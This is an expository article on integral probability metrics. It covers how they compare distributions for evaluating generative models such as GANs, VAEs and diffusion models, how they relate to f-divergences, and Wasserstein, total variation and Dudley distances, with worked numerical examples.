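# Integral probability metrics for evaluating generative models and defining their excess risk

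## Generative models and the problem of comparing distributions

An integral probability metric (IPM) is a distance between two probability distributions. Given a class of real-valued functions, it is the largest difference between any function's average under one distribution and its average under the other. Researchers use IPMs to test whether two samples come from the same source, and to train generative models and score them afterward. A generative model is a program that produces new data, such as images or audio, resembling a collection of examples. IPMs also give one way to define a generative model's excess risk, or how much worse it does than the best possible model.

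### From noise to samples

The models discussed here use a generator, a learned map G that takes random noise z, often a vector of independent Gaussian numbers, and returns a sample G(z). Because z is random, G(z) is random too, and its distribution is called the learned distribution Q. The generator defines Q without needing an explicit formula for it. For example, if z is uniform between 0 and 1 and G(z) = z², half of the outputs fall below 0.25, even though the noise is spread evenly. A neural network with millions of parameters stretches and squeezes the noise distribution in a similar way, but in many dimensions.

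Q should match the target distribution P, the unknown source of the training data. The modeller has only a finite sample of n examples, and the empirical distribution Pₙ puts weight 1/n on each of them. Makridakis (2026), in *Variational Principles and Machine Learning*, describes training as a search, among all the distributions that networks of a given architecture can produce, for the one closest to Pₙ, in the hope that it will also be close to P. The restriction to an architecture matters because without it the closest distribution to Pₙ is Pₙ itself, which only reproduces training examples.

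Yi, Sun and Li (2023) point out in *On the Generalization of Diffusion Model* that the empirical distribution converges to the target as the sample grows. A measure of closeness alone will therefore eventually give a high rating to a model that only resamples its training data, even though that model never generates anything new.

### How three kinds of generator learn

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which pairs the generator G with a second network, the discriminator D. Given a sample, D outputs a probability that it came from the training data rather than from G. Each round of training adjusts D to raise the average of log D(x) on real examples plus the average of log(1 − D(G(z))) on generated ones, and then adjusts G to lower the second average. Early in training, D gives generated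 samples probabilities near zero, so the second average is nearly flat and G gets almost no gradient. The usual remedy is to train G to maximise log D(G(z)) instead. The procedure never computes the probability of an image under Q.

The variational autoencoder (VAE) of Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, does start from probabilities. A decoder network turns a latent code z, drawn from a standard Gaussian, into a distribution over data points. The likelihood of a data point x is then an integral over every code that might have produced it, and with a neural network inside the integral nobody can evaluate it. A second network, the encoder, therefore takes x and returns a Gaussian q(z|x) over plausible codes, and training maximises a lower bound on the log-likelihood:

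log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The average is over codes from the encoder, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch defined below. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction of x, and the second keeps the codes close to the Gaussian that the decoder will later sample from. Kingma and Welling write the code as a mean plus a standard deviation times independent noise so that gradients can pass through the random draw.

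A diffusion model generates data by reversing a process that gradually adds noise. In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) add Gaussian noise to a training image x₀ in 1,000 small steps, until almost only noise remains. The image after t steps can be computed directly as xₜ = √ᾱₜ x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) ε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise and ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0. A network is trained on random images, steps and noise to predict ε from xₜ and t, with squared error as the loss. Generation starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts a portion of the predicted noise, adding a little fresh noise at every step except the last. The generator G is this whole chain of steps. *A Theoretical Perspective on DDPM* (2026) still gives a likelihood bound as the theoretical objective and squared-error noise prediction as the practical one.

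### Why held-out likelihood cannot always rank them

The classical way to compare probabilistic models is to average log q(x) over held-out examples, where q is the density of the learned distribution. A higher average indicates a better model. This works when both models have computable densities.

A GAN has no explicit density. Gui, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *A Review on Generative Adversarial Networks*, class it among implicit density models, which produce samples without an explicit hypothesis about their distribution. Often the density does not exist. If z has 100 coordinates and the output is a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, which is 12,288 numbers, then the outputs of a smooth generator lie on a surface of at most 100 dimensions, which has zero volume in the space of images. Adding noise to every output creates a density, but Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein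 GAN*, cite an optimal noise level of about 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. That is enough to blur the pictures, so researchers leave the noise out when they display samples, and the likelihood is then for a different model from the one that produced the pictures. *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models* (2016), which estimates likelihoods by a sampling technique, also has to consider a different probabilistic model wherever the original likelihood is ill-defined.

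Goodfellow and colleagues tried another workaround, the Parzen window estimate, which draws samples from the generator, centres a small Gaussian bump on each, and treats the sum of the bumps as the density. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, their GAN scored 225 against 214 for the best of three rivals. They warned that the method has rather high variance and does poorly in high dimensions. The problem may be more serious than they warned. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) reports that on the same digits a simple model built with k-means, a clustering algorithm, scores 313, while samples from the true distribution score only 243.

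For a VAE, only a lower bound on the log-likelihood is available. The gap between the bound and the true log-likelihood equals the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution over codes and the true posterior, which we can't compute either. Suppose model A has a true average log-likelihood of −90 and a gap of 10, while model B has a true average of −95 and a gap of 2. Their bounds are −100 and −97, so model B has the higher bound even though model A has the higher log-likelihood.

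Diffusion models usually come with a likelihood bound too, but Ho and colleagues found that a better bound did not mean better images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, training on the full bound gave a code length of at most 3.70 bits per dimension (lower is better), and training on the simpler squared error gave at most 3.75. But the second model had a much better Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard image score on which lower is also better, with 3.17 against 13.51.

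Theis and colleagues argue that even exact likelihoods would not show how good a model's samples are. A lookup table of training images, with imperceptible noise added to each, generates excellent samples but has a very poor likelihood on unseen data. A model can also have a good likelihood and poor samples. If an excellent density p is mixed with white noise q in the proportions 0.01p + 0.99q, 99% of the samples are noise. Yet the log-likelihood of any image falls by at most log 100, about 4.61 nats (units of the natural logarithm), while differences between models on CIFAR-10 can run into the thousands. Likelihood is still the right criterion for compression, and Theis and colleagues advise evaluating a model on the application it is meant for.

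### Divergences that depend on density ratios

Likelihood is closely tied to the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For distributions P and Q with densities p and q,

KL(P‖Q) = ∫ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) ) dx.

Splitting the logarithm in KL(P‖Q) gives the average of log p(x) under P minus the average of log q(x) under P. The first term does not depend on the model, so with unlimited data, maximising likelihood is the same as minimising KL(P‖Q). The divergence is never negative, is zero only when P and Q agree, and is not symmetric. It is infinite if Q assigns zero probability to a region where P assigns positive probability.

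The Jensen–Shannon divergence removes the asymmetry and the infinities by comparing each distribution with the equal mixture M = (P + Q)/2:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M).

The Jensen–Shannon divergence JS(P, Q) lies between 0 and log 2, about 0.693. Let p and q be the densities of the data distribution P and the generator's distribution Q. For a fixed generator, the best possible GAN discriminator outputs p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)) at each point x, because a·log y + b·log(1 − y) is largest at y = a/(a + b). Goodfellow and colleagues substituted this discriminator into the training objective and obtained 2 JS(P, Q) − log 4. Training the generator on the original GAN objective with a perfect discriminator therefore minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

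The choice of divergence matters whenever the model cannot match the target exactly. Theis and colleagues fitted a single isotropic Gaussian to data from a mixture of Gaussians. Minimising KL(P‖Q) spread the Gaussian over all the data and the empty space in between, while minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence fitted one cluster well but left other parts of the data uncovered.

Both divergences compare distributions only through the ratio of their densities at each point, so they don't depend on how far apart the points are. Suppose P puts all its probability at 0 and Q puts all of it at θ. If θ ≠ 0, Q gives zero probability to the point 0, so KL(P‖Q) is infinite. The mixture M has probability ½ at each point, so KL(P‖M) = log(1/½) = log 2. The same holds for KL(Q‖M), so JS(P, Q) = log 2. Both divergences therefore have the same values at θ = 10 as at θ = 0.0001, and they drop to zero only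 at θ = 0.

Arjovsky and colleagues give the same example one dimension up, with two parallel line segments a distance |θ| apart. They show that an optimiser cannot move θ towards 0 by following the slope of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, because that slope is zero whenever θ is not 0. (Their formula for the divergence lacks the two factors of ½ that the value log 2 requires.) The average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one segment into the other is |θ|, which shrinks smoothly as θ approaches 0. They argue that the same conclusion holds when two distributions overlap only in a set of measure zero, and that low-dimensional surfaces in a high-dimensional space typically meet this way.

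The test set used to evaluate a generative model is a finite set of points, and any distribution with a density gives that set probability zero. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the test set's empirical distribution and any model with a density is therefore log 2, even if the model is the target distribution itself. An IPM uses only averages of functions, which one can estimate from samples without knowing a density.

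### Risk and excess risk in prediction

The concept of risk comes from supervised learning, where a predictor f receives an input x and guesses a label y. A loss function assigns a number to each guess. For example, the loss can be 0 for a correct category and 1 for a wrong one, or the squared difference between the guess and the label when the label is a quantity. The risk R(f) is the expected loss on a new pair (x, y) drawn from the same distribution as the training data.

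Even the best possible predictor can have positive risk. *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) gives the example of guessing a person's gender from height alone. If 60 per cent of people who are 1.70 metres tall are men, every rule errs on at least 40 per cent of them. The Bayes classifier, which always picks the more probable label, attains the lowest possible risk. A classifier's excess risk is its risk minus that minimum. A classifier that answers "woman" at 1.70 metres errs 60 per cent of the time at that height, which is 20 percentage points more than the Bayes classifier.

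Definitions of excess risk differ in what they take as the best achievable risk. *Deep learning* (2021) uses the lowest risk over all measurable functions, effectively every conceivable prediction rule. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) uses the lowest risk over the class of predictors from which the learner chooses. Only the first definition counts the error that arises because a network's architecture is too small, which can be large. *Deep learning* splits the excess risk into an approximation part, which reflects how well the class can imitate the optimal rule, and an estimation part, which comes from learning from a finite sample. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) lists a further part for imperfect optimisation and notes that risk and excess risk are both unknown in practice. One can measure only the empirical risk, the average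 loss on the sample at hand.

None of this carries over directly to a generator, because a given noise vector z has no correct image that could serve as a label for G(z). Grading samples one at a time is not enough either. If a model produces ten thousand flawless portraits of the same face, each sample is good but the distribution is wrong. Yi and colleagues add that classical theory measures the gap between performance on training data and on test data, whereas a generator does not take the training data as input.

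The loss −log q(x) does apply to single data points. Its risk is its average under P. The lowest attainable risk is the entropy of P, which a model reaches when Q = P, and the difference between the two is exactly KL(P‖Q). The Kullback–Leibler divergence is therefore already an excess risk, with the target distribution as the best model. But it again has the problems of missing densities and infinite values. Yi and colleagues build their definition of excess risk on an IPM instead.

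### Where the name comes from

Integral probability metrics (IPMs) are older than the generative models they are now used with. V. M. Zolotarev, whose article "Probability Metrics" appeared in 1984, studied them under the label "metrics with a ζ-structure". Alfred Müller gave them their present name in a 1997 paper, "Integral Probability Metrics and Their Generating Classes of Functions". "Integral" refers to the averages they compare, since the average of a function f under P is the integral of f with respect to P. GANs arrived in 2014 and, as Makridakis notes, the original version corresponds to the Jensen–Shannon divergence rather than to an IPM. Arjovsky and colleagues replaced that divergence with an IPM in 2017.

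## How a supremum over test functions becomes a distance

To build an IPM, one first chooses a function class F, a set of real-valued functions on the space that contains the data. Each member f is a test function. Write E_P f for the average of f under P. The distance is then

d_F(P, Q) = sup over f in F of |E_P f − E_Q f|.

The supremum, "sup", is the smallest number that none of these differences exceeds. A function in F that attains it, if one exists, is called a witness function, because its values show where the two distributions differ. Many classes are symmetric: they contain −f whenever they contain f. Mroueh, Sercu and Goel (2017) point out in *McGan* that the absolute value is then unnecessary, since either f or −f gives a positive difference. Without the absolute value, a witness function takes high values where P has more probability than Q and low values where P has less.

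The averages have to exist for any of this to work. In the 1997 paper that named IPMs, Müller allows only test functions that grow no faster than a fixed weight function, and only distributions under which that weight has a finite average. The distance itself may still be infinite. (Müller calls F the "generator" of the metric, which has nothing to do with generators that produce samples.)

### An example on three points

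Suppose the only possible outcomes are 0, 1 and 2. The table gives two distributions, the difference between them, and a witness function for each of two classes.

| | at 0 | at 1 | at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Q | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| P − Q | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Witness among functions bounded by 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Witness among 1-Lipschitz functions | 0 | −1 | −2 |

For any test function,

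E_P f − E_Q f = 0.1·f(0) − 0.1·f(1) + 0·f(2) = 0.1·(f(0) − f(1)).

So we need to make f(0) − f(1) as large as the class allows. If f must stay between −1 and 1, the best choice is f(0) = 1 and f(1) = −1, and the distance is 0.2. Suppose instead that f must be 1-Lipschitz, meaning that its values at two points differ by at most the distance between them. Then f(0) − f(1) can be at most 1, so the distance is 0.1, and f(x) = −x attains it.

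The 1-Lipschitz value is the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is 0.1 here because turning P into Q means moving 0.1 of the probability from 0 to 1, a distance of 1. The bounded functions give 0.2, twice the total variation. On a scale from 0 to 1, total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same event. The outcome 0 attains this maximum, with probability 0.5 under P and 0.4 under Q, so the total variation is 0.1. Much of the literature, including Müller's paper, calls the doubled value total variation.

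Neither witness is unique. The value at 2 has no effect on the result, so the bounded witness can take any value from −1 to 1 there. *On the empirical estimation of integral probability metrics* (Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2012) shows that the Lipschitz calculation has the same form for any two finite samples. It is a linear program that maximises a weighted sum of the values of f at the sample points, with one constraint for each pair of points on how far their values can differ. Standard software solves it, and a formula then extends the solution from the sample points to the whole space without making it steeper.

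### Why it is only a pseudo-metric at first

A metric has to be symmetric and satisfy the triangle inequality, and it has to be zero exactly when its two arguments are equal. Symmetry holds because |E_P f − E_Q f| = |E_Q f − E_P f| for every f, so the two suprema are the same. For the triangle inequality, take a third distribution R and any f in F. Then

|E_P f − E_R f| ≤ |E_P f − E_Q f| + |E_Q f − E_R f| ≤ d_F(P, Q) + d_F(Q, R).

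The right-hand side does not depend on f, so it also bounds the supremum of the left-hand side over f, which is d_F(P, R). Also, d_F(P, P) = 0. None of these steps requires any assumption about F.

But d_F(P, Q) can be zero for two different distributions. If F contains only f(x) = x, the distance is the difference between the means. A distribution with half its probability at 0 and half at 2 has mean 1, and so does the distribution with all its probability at 1, so the distance between them is zero. If we add x² to the class, the averages of x² are 2 and 1, and the distance becomes 1. A function that has every property of a metric, except that it can be zero for two different distributions, is called a pseudo-metric, or in Müller's terminology a semimetric.

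For images, Mroueh and colleagues use a neural network to turn each image into a list of features, then compare the average features of real and generated images. For a fixed network, two distributions with the same average features are again at distance zero, even if they differ in other ways. Mroueh and colleagues' second class of test functions uses products of features, like x² in the small example, so the comparison also includes covariances.

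The IPM is a metric exactly when F separates distributions, meaning that whenever two distributions differ, at least one f in F has different averages under them. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2017) give a test for this in *On the Discrimination-Generalization Trade-off in GANs*. If P and Q agree on the averages of f₁ and f₂, they also agree on the average of any combination a + b·f₁ + c·f₂. F therefore separates distributions if such combinations of its members come arbitrarily close to every bounded continuous function, even if F is small. On a compact space, such as a closed and bounded set of images, this condition is also necessary.

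On the points 0, 1 and 2, the functions x and x² are enough to pass the test, because adding multiples of them to a constant can produce any three values. On a compact set of images, the class of single neurons σ(w·x + b) passes it, because weighted sums of these neurons can approximate every continuous function. Here the weights w and offset b are arbitrary, and σ is a fixed continuous function that is not a polynomial.

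Separation guarantees a nonzero distance between different distributions, but that distance may be tiny. With the class {x, 0.001x²}, the two distributions of mean 1 are at distance 0.001, although they have no outcome in common. Zhang and colleagues point out that a class of neural networks can likewise separate distributions and still give a weak distance, so separation does not explain why larger and deeper networks help in practice.

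### What a small distance guarantees

The definition also guarantees that, for every f in F, the average of f under the learned distribution differs from its average under the target distribution by at most d_F. An estimate of the target average from generated samples therefore has an error of at most d_F, plus a sampling error that shrinks as more samples are generated. Müller's motivation was similar. Many models in applied probability are too complex for exact calculation, so people approximate them, and most of the quantities they want to know are averages of some function.

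Suppose a generator produces daily rainfall totals whose distribution is a Wasserstein-1 distance of 0.3 mm from the real one. Then the mean of the generated totals is wrong by at most 0.3 mm. The same bound applies to the average amount of rain above a 20 mm threshold, because max(x − 20, 0) is also 1-Lipschitz. If flood damage rises by at most £5 for each extra millimetre, the estimate of average damage is wrong by at most £1.50.

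The guarantee does not cover the probability of a completely dry day, because the function that equals 1 at zero rainfall and 0 everywhere else jumps at zero and so is not Lipschitz. A generator could be perfect except for turning every dry day into 0.1 mm of drizzle. It would be within 0.1 mm of the real distribution but would never produce a dry day.

Some functions outside F also obey the same bound, and Müller characterises the full set of functions that do. It includes weighted averages of members of F, members plus a constant, and members multiplied by any number between −1 and 1. This set can be much larger than F. For example, the Kolmogorov distance is the largest gap between two cumulative distribution functions on the real line, and its class contains only functions that jump from 0 to 1 at some threshold. Müller shows that the bound holds for every function whose rises and falls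 add up to at most 1. So if two cumulative distribution functions never differ by more than 0.05, the averages of any increasing function with values between 0 and 1 under the two distributions also differ by at most 0.05.

### Enlarging and rescaling the class

Adding functions to F can raise the distance but never lower it, because the supremum is then over more functions. The distance stays the same for every pair of distributions if the new functions already obeyed the old bound. A larger class therefore gives a guarantee about more functions, but the bound may be larger.

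Multiplying every function in F by a positive constant c multiplies the distance by c. In the three-point example, functions bounded by ½ instead of 1 give 0.1 instead of 0.2 for the same distributions. An IPM value means little unless one knows the class and its scale, and values computed with different classes are not comparable.

The class also needs some limit on size or steepness. *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* (Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2009) considers the class of all measurable functions, for which the distance is 0 if P = Q and infinite otherwise. It is infinite because functions in this class can be multiplied by any number, however large. For example, multiplying f(x) = −x by a million turns the difference of 0.1 into 100,000.

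### The distance as a classification problem

An IPM also measures how well a classifier from F can tell samples of P from samples of Q. Suppose each point comes from P with probability τ, and then has the label +1, or from Q with probability 1 − τ, and then has the label −1. The classifier computes f(x) and guesses the label from its sign. In their 2012 paper, Sriperumbudur and colleagues use a loss of −f(x)/τ when the label is +1 and f(x)/(1 − τ) when it is −1. The classifier's risk is

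τ·E_P[−f/τ] + (1 − τ)·E_Q[f/(1 − τ)] = E_Q f − E_P f.

If F is symmetric, the smallest risk that any classifier f in F can achieve is −d_F(P, Q), the negative of the IPM. This is the classifier's risk, not the generator's. Unusually, the loss is negative for correct guesses and becomes more negative as |f(x)| grows. Without a limit on F, a classifier could therefore lower its risk indefinitely by scaling up f, which is the same problem that arises when F contains all measurable functions.

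In the three-point example, the bounded witness has values 1, −1 and 0. With τ = ½, its average loss is −2·(0.5 − 0.3) = −0.4 on points from P and 2·(0.4 − 0.4) = 0 on points from Q, so its risk is −0.2. Someone who follows the witness, guessing P at 0 and Q at 1 and tossing a coin at 2, is wrong 45 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. The original GAN's discriminator uses a logarithmic loss instead, which is why it leads to the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

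The same paper relates the distance to how steep a classifier must be. Suppose a classifier f is at least 1 on every point of one finite sample and at most −1 on every point of the other, so its averages over the two samples differ by at least 2. If f changes by at most L times the distance between any two points, those averages differ by at most L times W, the Wasserstein-1 distance between the samples. So L must be at least 2/W. When W is 0.1, any such classifier must have an L of at least 20, if one exists.

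### How IPMs differ from f-divergences

The Kullback–Leibler and Jensen–Shannon divergences belong to a family called f-divergences. Here the "f" stands for a convex function rather than a test function, so it is clearer to write φ for it:

D_φ(P‖Q) = E_Q[φ(p/q)],

where p and q are the densities. The choice φ(t) = t log t gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Where the points lie again has no effect: if we move the middle point of the example from 1 to 10 and keep all the probabilities, KL(P‖Q) remains about 0.025, while the Wasserstein-1 distance rises from 0.1 to 1.

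An f-divergence can also be written as a supremum over test functions, which makes the comparison with IPMs more direct. In the form that Sriperumbudur and colleagues use,

D_φ(P‖Q) = sup over all f of (E_P f − E_Q φ*(f)), where φ*(t) = sup over u of (tu − φ(u)).

For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, φ*(t) = e^(t−1), so large values of f incur an exponentially large penalty under Q, and the supremum can be finite even though f is unrestricted. An IPM replaces φ*(f) with f, which removes this penalty, so the function class must keep the supremum finite. IPMs therefore differ from one another in their function class, whereas φ-divergences all use every function and differ in the penalty φ*.

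Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove that total variation, up to a constant factor, is the only non-trivial distance that is both an IPM and an f-divergence. The trivial cases are the distance that is always zero, which comes from a class of constant functions, and the distance that is either zero or infinite. The proof starts from the fact that every IPM is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality. An f-divergence has both properties only if φ consists of two straight lines that meet at t = 1, and every such φ gives a multiple of the total absolute difference between p and q. With φ(t) = |t − 1|, the three-point example gives 0.4·0.25 + 0.4·0.25 + 0.2·0 = 0.2, which equals the supremum over functions bounded by 1.

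They also state in their theorem that F must be the class of all functions under a fixed bound. This is too strong as stated. The distance is unique, but more than one class produces it. Müller obtains it from a much smaller class, which contains only functions equal to 2 on some event and 0 elsewhere.

Later work combines the two families. *(f,Γ)-Divergences* (2020) keeps the penalty of an f-divergence but takes the supremum over a restricted function class Γ. Birmpa and Hall (2026), in *Graph-Informed Adversarial Modeling*, who study such divergences for training GANs, give an equivalent form that holds under suitable conditions:

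inf over R of (d_Γ(P, R) + D_φ(R‖Q)).

Here "inf" is the infimum, or greatest lower bound, and R ranges over all distributions. Choosing R = Q leaves only the IPM, and choosing R = P leaves only the f-divergence, so the combined divergence is never larger than either. In the earlier example with all of P at 0 and all of Q at θ, combining the Kullback–Leibler divergence with 1-Lipschitz functions gives |θ| instead of infinity. The combined divergence is not an IPM, and Birmpa and Hall note that some standard proofs do not carry over to it, partly because it lacks a triangle inequality.

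## Continuous, bounded and Lipschitz test functions

### Continuity sets no scale

Continuity is a modest requirement for a test function, since it means only that f(x) changes little when x changes little enough. Let F contain every bounded continuous function. Each function's bound ensures that its averages exist, but no single bound holds for the whole class.

This class separates distributions. To see why, take a closed set A, write d(x, A) for the distance from x to A, and consider

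f_k(x) = max(0, 1 − k·d(x, A)).

This function equals 1 on A and falls to 0 within a distance 1/k of it. As k grows, its average under P approaches the probability P(A). So if every bounded continuous function has the same average under P and Q, every closed set has the same probability under both, which implies that P and Q are identical.

The distance still can't measure how much P and Q differ, for the same reason as with the class of all measurable functions. Any multiple of a bounded continuous function is also bounded and continuous, so the supremum is 0 when P and Q are equal and infinite otherwise. Any definition that uses continuous test functions, including the excess risk of Yi and colleagues, therefore needs a further restriction on them for its values to be informative.

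### Bounding the values

The obvious restriction on f is |f(x)| ≤ 1 everywhere. If f need not be continuous, the best choice is f = 1 wherever P has the higher density and f = −1 wherever Q does. The supremum is then the integral of |p − q|, which is twice the total variation. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, also describe total variation as the smallest probability that X and Y differ, over all joint distributions in which X has distribution P and Y has distribution Q. Total variation is therefore the least probability that must be moved to turn P into Q, where a short move counts as much as a long one.

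Requiring the bounded test functions to be continuous does not change the supremum. Let P be uniform on [0, 1] and Q uniform on [1, 2]. The ideal test function jumps from 1 to −1 at x = 1. A continuous function can fall in a straight line from 1 at 1 − ε to −1 at 1 + ε. Its average is 1 − ε/2 under P and −(1 − ε/2) under Q, a difference of 2 − ε. No continuous function reaches 2, so the continuous class has no witness function here, but the supremum is still 2. Müller proves the general case by approximating any bounded function with continuous ones whose average error, under P and Q together, is arbitrarily small. *Geometrical Insights for Implicit Generative Modeling* (Bottou, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2019) accordingly writes total variation as a supremum over continuous functions. Its functions take values between 0 and 1, a range half as wide, so its formula has no factor of 2.

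A small total variation is a strong guarantee. If the total variation between two distributions is 0.01, their expected values for any loss between 0 and 1 differ by at most 0.01, however erratic the loss is. But a finite sample is almost never close in total variation to any distribution of interest.

If P has a density, it gives the n data points probability 0, while the empirical distribution Pₙ gives them probability 1. The total variation is therefore 1, its maximum, for every n, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is always log 2. Continuous test functions have the same problem. Take 1,000 points in the interval [0, 1], and let f be −1 except for a spike a billionth wide that rises to 1 at each point. The spikes cover at most a millionth of the interval, so if P is uniform, the averages of f under P and Pₙ differ by at least 1.999998.

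The bounded class works no better for comparing two samples. Sriperumbudur and colleagues show that when the samples share no points, the function that equals 1 on every point of the first sample and −1 on every point of the second always solves the linear program for this class. The estimated distance is then 2 on their doubled scale, wherever the points are, even if both samples come from the same distribution. They mention that for distributions with densities, one can instead smooth each sample into a density estimate and compare the estimates. But a generator's output distribution often has no density, so this remedy often fails for generative models.

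### Bounding the slope

We can rule out the spikes by limiting how steep the test functions are instead of how large their values are. A continuous function can climb from −1 to 1 within half a billionth of a unit. A 1-Lipschitz function can take any values but cannot be this steep, because |f(x) − f(y)| is at most the distance d(x, y). The IPM over the 1-Lipschitz functions is the Wasserstein-1 distance.

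That distance also has a definition in terms of transport. A transport plan is a joint distribution of a pair (X, Y) in which X has distribution P and Y has distribution Q. It specifies how much probability goes from each place to each other place, and its cost is the average of d(X, Y). Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality is the theorem that the two definitions agree:

sup over 1-Lipschitz f of (E_P f − E_Q f) = min over transport plans of E[d(X, Y)].

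It requires both distributions to have a finite first moment, that is, a finite average distance from some fixed point. Without this condition the left side may be undefined. A Cauchy distribution, for example, has tails so heavy that it has no mean. Shifting it by 1 moves every point a distance of 1, so the minimum average distance needed to turn the original into the shifted copy is at most 1. But the 1-Lipschitz function f(x) = x has no average under either distribution.

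One half of the theorem takes a single line. For any plan and any 1-Lipschitz f,

E_P f − E_Q f = E[f(X) − f(Y)] ≤ E[d(X, Y)].

When probability moves from one point to another, the value of a 1-Lipschitz test function changes by at most the distance moved. The difference between the function's means under the two distributions is therefore at most the smallest average distance that any transport plan can achieve.

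Equality is harder to prove. Suppose first that P and Q are supported on finitely many points. Finding the optimal plan is then a linear program, which minimises a linear function subject to fixed totals of mass leaving and reaching each point. Every linear program has a dual with the same optimal value. The dual here maximises E_P u − E_Q v over functions u and v that satisfy u(x) − v(y) ≤ d(x, y) for all x and y. Bottou and colleagues quote the version of this result for general distributions.

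It remains to merge u and v into one function. Given v, the largest u that the constraint allows is

u(x) = min over y of (v(y) + d(x, y)).

For each y, the expression in brackets is a 1-Lipschitz function of x, and a minimum of 1-Lipschitz functions is 1-Lipschitz, so u is too. Choosing y = x shows that u(x) ≤ v(x). Replacing v by u therefore cannot decrease the term −E_Q v, and the constraint still holds because u is 1-Lipschitz. So the single function u does at least as well as the pair. *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) makes the same reduction using the lemma that a function has this minimum form exactly when it is 1-Lipschitz.

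*Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors* (2025) proves, as an intermediate result, that some 1-Lipschitz function f attains the supremum when first moments are finite. For this witness and an optimal transport plan, the two sides of the one-line inequality are equal, so f(X) − f(Y) = d(X, Y) for almost every pair (X, Y) in the plan. The witness therefore decreases as steeply as the Lipschitz condition allows from each point to the points that receive its probability mass.

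### The same shift under both limits

Let P put probability ½ on each of 0 and 1, and let Q put ½ on each of 0 and 1 + h, with h > 0. The optimal transport plan leaves the mass at 0 in place and moves the other half by h, so the Wasserstein-1 distance is h/2. The 1-Lipschitz test function f(x) = −x attains this value, since E_P[f] − E_Q[f] = h/2.

For the bounded class, setting f(1) = 1 and f(1 + h) = −1 gives the largest possible difference, ½·1 − ½·(−1) = 1. The distance is therefore 1 whether h is 0.001 or 100, while the Wasserstein-1 distance grows from 0.0005 to 50. At h = 0.001, the bounded test function has to fall by 2 over an interval of length 0.001, a slope of 2,000 in absolute value, which the slope limit for the Wasserstein-1 distance rules out.

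Neither total variation nor the Wasserstein-1 distance is always the stricter of the two. Gibbs and Su give an example, due to Richard Dudley, in which a distribution puts probability 1 − 1/n on 0 and 1/n on the point n. Its total variation from a point mass at 0 is 1/n, which goes to 0 as n grows, but its Wasserstein-1 distance from the point mass is (1/n)·n = 1 for every n. One sample in a million can thus contribute as much to the Wasserstein-1 distance as all the others together, if it lies far enough away. On a set of diameter D, the Wasserstein-1 distance is at most D times the total variation, because no probability has to move further than D.

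### Weak convergence

Weak convergence, a standard notion of convergence for distributions, gives a way to judge these classes. A sequence Pₙ converges weakly to P if the average of f under Pₙ approaches its average under P for every bounded continuous f. For example, the point mass at 1/n converges weakly to the point mass at 0 as n grows, and empirical distributions converge weakly to their target with probability 1 as the sample grows.

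Weak convergence requires the average of each bounded continuous f to converge. How large n must be can depend on f, and a steeper f may take longer. An IPM takes the supremum over the whole class at each n, so it converges to zero only if the averages converge uniformly over the class. The bounded continuous functions therefore define weak convergence when taken one at a time, while the supremum over those bounded by 1 gives total variation, up to a constant factor. Convergence in total variation implies weak convergence, but the converse is false. For example, the point masses at 1/n converge weakly to the point mass at 0, and their total variation distance from it is always 1.

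When does weak convergence make an IPM go to zero? Müller quotes a theorem that answers this exactly. It happens for every weakly convergent sequence if and only if F meets two conditions:

- F is equicontinuous: around each point, and for any tolerance, there is one neighbourhood in which no member of F changes by more than that tolerance.
- The gap between a function's highest and lowest values has a common bound over all of F.

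The functions bounded by 1 fail the first condition because they can be arbitrarily steep. The 1-Lipschitz functions satisfy the first but fail the second on an unbounded space, as in Dudley's example. On a bounded space they satisfy both, and Gibbs and Su confirm that the Wasserstein-1 distance then goes to zero exactly when the sequence converges weakly. On an unbounded space it goes to zero when the sequence converges weakly and the average distance from a fixed point also converges to its value under the limit. *First-order sensitivity of the optimal value in a Markov decision model* (2019) proves this as part of a more general result for test functions that satisfy |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ d(x, y)^α for some α between 0 and 1. In the general result, the average of the distance raised to the power α must converge. With α = ½, the distance in Dudley's example is (1/n)·√n = 1/√n, which goes to zero.

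The opposite implication, from a vanishing IPM to weak convergence, needs F to contain enough functions. A class can separate distributions and still be too small. Müller constructs an example on the real line whose members are 1-Lipschitz, bounded by 1, and satisfy |f(x) − f(0)| ≤ 1/|x|. This class separates distributions, but the IPM between a point mass at n and a point mass at 0 is at most 1/n. It therefore tends to zero as n grows, even though the point masses at n do not converge weakly to the point mass at 0.

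### Limiting values and slope together

The Dudley class, or bounded-Lipschitz class, limits both the size and the slope of f. Sriperumbudur and colleagues require the largest value of |f| plus the largest slope of f to be at most 1. Müller instead allows each to be as large as 1, which changes the distance by a factor of at most 2. The class meets both conditions above. It also contains scaled-down copies of the functions f_k for every closed set, so convergence in the Dudley distance implies weak convergence. The Dudley distance therefore separates distributions and goes to zero exactly when a sequence converges weakly, on both bounded and unbounded spaces.

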